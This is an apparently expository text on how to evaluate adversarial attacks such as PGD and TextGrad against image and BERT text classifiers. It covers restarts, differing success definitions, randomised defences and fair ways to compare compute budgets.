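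The chance p that one run succeeds on an image depends on the number of steps, the step size, the loss and the choice of starting points. More runs give the attack more tries at each image, and testing more images reduces the effect of luck on the measured success rate. At a success rate near 50%, attacking all 10,000 test images instead of 1,000 cuts the margin of error from about three percentage points to one.

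Even a stated restart count can be ambiguous. Hou and colleagues allow TextGrad at most ten restarts but don't say whether this includes the first run, so a sentence that survives the attack may have gone through ten runs or eleven.

Reported results also depend on which point of each run the attack returns. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), found that the PGD code in four widely used Python libraries returned only the last point, even if the model had misclassified an earlier one. On a network with the k-Winners-Take-All defence, which makes the loss surface jagged, the attack missed earlier errors in this way on 23% of the images. Counting them would have lowered the network's measured robust accuracy from 67% to about 44%. The fault also makes restarts look more useful than they are, because a second run may recover an error that the first run found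 but did not return.

Papers also define success differently. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, an attack succeeds if it changes the model's prediction, even if the original prediction was wrong. One model in the paper classified 87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and PGD changed 85% of its predictions. If the attack covered the whole test set, 15% of the predictions stayed the same. Those could include any of the 13% that were wrong from the start, so the model's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 2% to 15%.

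### Three runs, three success rates

Suppose that a model classifies ten images correctly and an attacker runs PGD three times on each, without stopping at the first error.

| Run | Images broken | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| 2 | 1, 2, 5 | 30% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 50% |

Across three runs on the ten images, the average success rate is 40% and the best run reaches 50%. The any-run rate is 70%, because the attack fails in all three runs only on images 8, 9 and 10. A paper could therefore report the model's robust accuracy as 60%, 50% or 30%. The right figure is 30%, because the attacker has found adversarial examples for seven of the ten images.

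Readers cannot convert between the average success rate per run and the any-run rate, which is the share of images that at least one run breaks. Three runs with an average success rate of 30% could have an any-run rate of 30% if they all break the same images, or 90% if no two runs break the same image.

The share of first-run survivors that later runs break depends on which run comes first. In the order shown, six images survive the first run and later runs break three of them (50%). If run 3 had come first, later runs would have broken two of five survivors (40%), and if run 2 had come first, four of seven (57%).

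An evaluator can remove this element of luck by recording which runs broke each image. If c of k runs broke an image, the chance that j runs picked at random from the k all miss it is

C(k − c, j) / C(k, j)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. Only run 1 broke image 4, for example, so one of the three possible pairs of runs misses it. Averaging over all ten images gives an expected any-run rate of 40% for one run, 57% for two and 70% for three. One experiment thus yields the whole restart curve.

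An attacker can work out the average and the best single run only by trying every image in every run. If the attacker had dropped each image after its first error, run 2 would have covered six images and run 3 only five. That would have taken 21 runs on single images instead of 30, and the any-run rate would still be 70%.

The gains in the example shrink from 17 points to 13, and on an averaged restart curve the gain from each additional run can never be larger than the one before. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, prove a general version for sets of different attacks, in which an attack never adds more to a set than to a smaller set contained in it. If a published curve suddenly drops faster after many runs, the likely causes are chance or a change in settings between runs.

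### The 2019 guidance and later practice

Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to try random starts at least once, to check that they don't change the result much, and note that earlier work found ten or more starting points effective. They also ask evaluators to disclose all the attack's settings, especially the number of steps, and explain how they chose them. Choosing settings can hide extra runs. An evaluator who tries 20 step sizes and counts every image that any of them broke has in effect used 20 runs, even if they report only one.

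Ten runs are a reasonable first check, but testing some of the image defences required far more. Carlini and colleagues argue that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. Similarly, few could do ten runs but not a hundred. They also warn that an evaluation can follow their whole checklist and still be wrong.

Pintor and colleagues say researchers mostly neglected this guidance because it is hard to apply. They cite 13 later defences whose robustness the designers had again overestimated.

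The 2025 study of differential attention reports both an average over runs and a separate result for three random starts per input, so readers can see that its comparison of models does not depend on the counting rule. But it does not state the number of PGD steps, the step size or the number of runs averaged, and it shows the restart results only in a chart. Readers therefore cannot calculate what share of the surviving inputs the restarts broke.

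The SecML-Torch tutorial lays out its results more clearly. It runs 20 steps of PGD three times on 20 CIFAR-10 images and prints the accuracy after each run, then the accuracy when an image counts as broken if any run succeeds. The example cannot show whether restarts help, because the first run already reduces robust accuracy to 0% and leaves no images for later runs to break. The text describes the model as a robust one from the RobustBench leaderboard, but the code loads a network from a different collection.

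### Models with random outputs

The any-run rule, which counts an attack as successful if any run succeeds, is misleading when the model makes random choices, because repetition alone eventually produces an error. The classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested was one such model.

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model. It adds random noise to its internal representation of an image, classifies the result, and repeats this 100 times with different noise. It then returns the most frequent class, but on CIFAR-10 it rejects the image if that class appears fewer than 33 times. With new noise for each submission, it would reject even an unaltered image that it normally accepts if the image were submitted enough times.

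Wrong answers accumulate over repeated submissions in the same way. Addepalli and colleagues give a 0.45% chance of a wrong answer on an image that counts as correctly classified. At that rate, submitting each such image 100 times would produce at least one error on 36% of them without any attack.

To avoid this, Addepalli and colleagues drew a set of noise vectors in advance and used the same set throughout each series of runs. This makes the model deterministic, so repetition alone cannot produce an error. With the noise fixed, increasing the number of PGD runs from one to ten lowered robust accuracy only slightly, from 54.61% to 54.57% on CIFAR-10 and from 29.16% to 29.01% on CIFAR-100.

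Fixed noise is the right choice for testing whether the box of allowed perturbations contains an adversarial example. But if the deployed model draws new noise and people can resubmit an image, repetition is a real way to attack it. An evaluator should then submit the altered and unaltered images equally often and report how often each produces an error, since the difference measures what the attack itself contributes.

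Holding a model's random choices fixed also tests the attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest that if the attack still fails, it probably doesn't work properly.

Randomness in the attack does not cause the same problem. TextGrad samples its texts at random, but the BERT models it attacks classify deterministically, so a text that fools one of them once will fool it every time.

### Counting the cost

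The simplest measure of how much compute an attack uses is the number of runs times the number of steps per run. This equals the number of gradient computations if each step computes one gradient, as in PGD.

The total number of steps across restarts greatly understates TextGrad's computation. Ten runs take 200 steps but require 4,000 gradient computations, because each step uses 20 sampled texts. The attacked model also has to classify the final texts, and other language models propose the candidate words and compare fluency. A full account would list the calls to each model separately.

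The extra computation that restarts require can change how one attack compares with another. On AG News, Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with BBA, a search that chooses each query using a statistical model of its earlier ones. BBA succeeded on 74.70% of the inputs with at most 2,000 queries each. TextGrad succeeded on 68.87% without restarts and nearly matched BBA with them, at 74.51%. With restarts, TextGrad could use up to 4,000 gradient computations per input. Each one takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, whereas a query takes only a forward pass.

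TextGrad was faster than BBA on SST-2, averaging 3.65 seconds against 9.41. Its first run succeeds on most sentences, so its average number of model calls is far below its maximum. Computers can also process its 20 sampled texts in parallel, while BBA needs the results of some queries before it can choose others. An evaluation should therefore report the average and maximum number of model calls, the running time, and the hardware.

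### Images and text side by side

The share of survivors broken is the most convenient figure for comparing images with text. Survivors exclude inputs that the model misclassified from the start, so the share is the same whether or not a paper includes those inputs in its totals. The next table compares Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, two of Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST networks and the BERT models that Hou and colleagues attacked.

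| Data and source | Training | Runs | Steps per run | Survivors broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | Adversarial | 20 | 40 | 3% |
| MNIST, Mosbach and colleagues | Adversarial | 10,000 | 200 | 5% |
| MNIST, Mosbach and colleagues | Logit squeezing | 10,000 | 200 | 87% |
| SST-2, Hou and colleagues | Ordinary | Up to 10 | 20 | 33% |
| MNLI, Hou and colleagues | Ordinary | Up to 10 | 20 | 27% |
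| AG News, Hou and colleagues | Ordinary | Up to 10 | 20 | 18% |
| QNLI, Hou and colleagues | Ordinary | Up to 10 | 20 | 15% |
| RTE, Hou and colleagues | Ordinary | Up to 10 | 20 | 14% |

On every text dataset, restarts broke a larger share of the inputs that survived the first run than they did on the two adversarially trained image networks. This does not show that restarts help more on text, because the text models had no defence. An undefended BERT model is better compared with an undefended image classifier, on which the first run usually leaves almost no survivors.

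Images survive the attack because the networks were adversarially trained, whereas texts survive largely because TextGrad limits word changes. With a looser limit, the first run would break more of the texts and leave a different set for later runs to attack.

The number of runs also differs by a factor of up to a thousand. Other image experiments allow a comparison at ten runs, about the maximum for TextGrad. Ten runs broke 2% of the surviving images on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, 4% on a CIFAR-10 network trained the same way, and 9% on ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels. With the fixed noise of Addepalli and colleagues, the share was at most 0.5%. The text results are still higher, at 14% to 33%, but all these image networks were adversarially trained, so the difference could come from the training rather than the kind of input.

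Restarts can also break most of the images that survive the first run, as they did on the network with logit squeezing. That network's accuracy between 1 and 10,000 runs is unknown, so it is unclear whether ten runs would have broken more or less than TextGrad's restarts did.

The ranking of the text datasets is not reliable either. The 14% for RTE is probably eight of 58 survivors, so the true share could be from about 7% to 25%, a range that includes the results for QNLI and AG News.

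### A fair test

A fair comparison would use both ordinary and adversarially trained models for images and for text. The evaluator could adjust ε for images and the limit on word changes for text until the first run succeeds on about half the inputs for each model, so that later runs have a similar number of inputs left to attack. Every attack would get the same number of gradient computations and other model calls.

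The evaluator should then try several ways of dividing that budget between longer runs and more restarts, because the two help on different inputs. Suppose that 100 images survive a short first attack. On 50 of them, every starting point leads to an error, but only after 400 steps. On the other 50, each run has a 10% chance of reaching an error at step 100 and otherwise never reaches one. The table gives the expected number of images misclassified.

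| Total steps per image | One long run | Runs of 100 steps | Runs of 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| 500 | 55 | 20 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 33 | 60 |

With 300 steps, short runs do best because the budget is too small to break the first group of images. With 1,000 steps, one long run breaks far more images than ten short runs, but two runs of 500 steps break the most. Someone who tested only the 300-step budget would conclude that restarts are the better use of steps, while someone who compared only one long run with ten short ones at 1,000 steps would conclude the opposite and miss that two runs work best.

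Evaluators should therefore publish the full curve of success against the number of gradient computations, and they can add a summary. Liu and colleagues use the average number of steps an input withstands, which they calculate by adding up the share of unbroken inputs after every step. This sum grows without limit if some inputs never break, so evaluators have to stop it at the total budget to make comparisons. In the example with 1,000 steps, the average is 655 for the long run, 826 for the runs of 100 steps and 637 for the runs of 500.

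It also helps to check whether runs are long enough. Pintor and colleagues track the best loss found so far and treat a run as unfinished if at least 1% of its total improvement came in the last ten steps. If the long run does better but many of the short runs are unfinished, the result shows only that the short runs stopped too soon.

Addepalli and colleagues compared one run of 1,000 steps with ten runs of 100 steps each. On their own model, the long run left 54.55% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the ten short runs left 54.57%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 29.08% and 29.01%. A single run of 100 steps did almost as well, so neither approach had enough room for improvement to show an advantage.

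The two attacks being compared should run on the same inputs, and the evaluator should report how many inputs each one broke that the other missed. Attacks with equal success rates can still break quite different inputs, and then splitting the budget between them is better than giving it all to either one.

Attacks on text need a further check because they can change the text's meaning. The attack would have to continue after its first success and save the texts that fool the model in each run. Annotators who don't know which run produced a text could then label a random selection, mixed with unaltered texts to measure the annotators' error rate. A second success curve would count an input as broken only once the annotators had accepted one of its altered texts.

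Checking whether later runs produce valid texts less often would take a large test. Suppose annotators give the original label to 43.5% of the successful texts from first runs, the average for TextGrad on SST-2, but to 30% of those from later runs. The evaluator would need about 200 texts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Restarts broke 3.2% of the SST-2 inputs, so collecting 200 later successes would require attacking about 6,200 sentences. On AG News, where restarts broke 5.6% of the inputs, about 3,500 news items would be enough.
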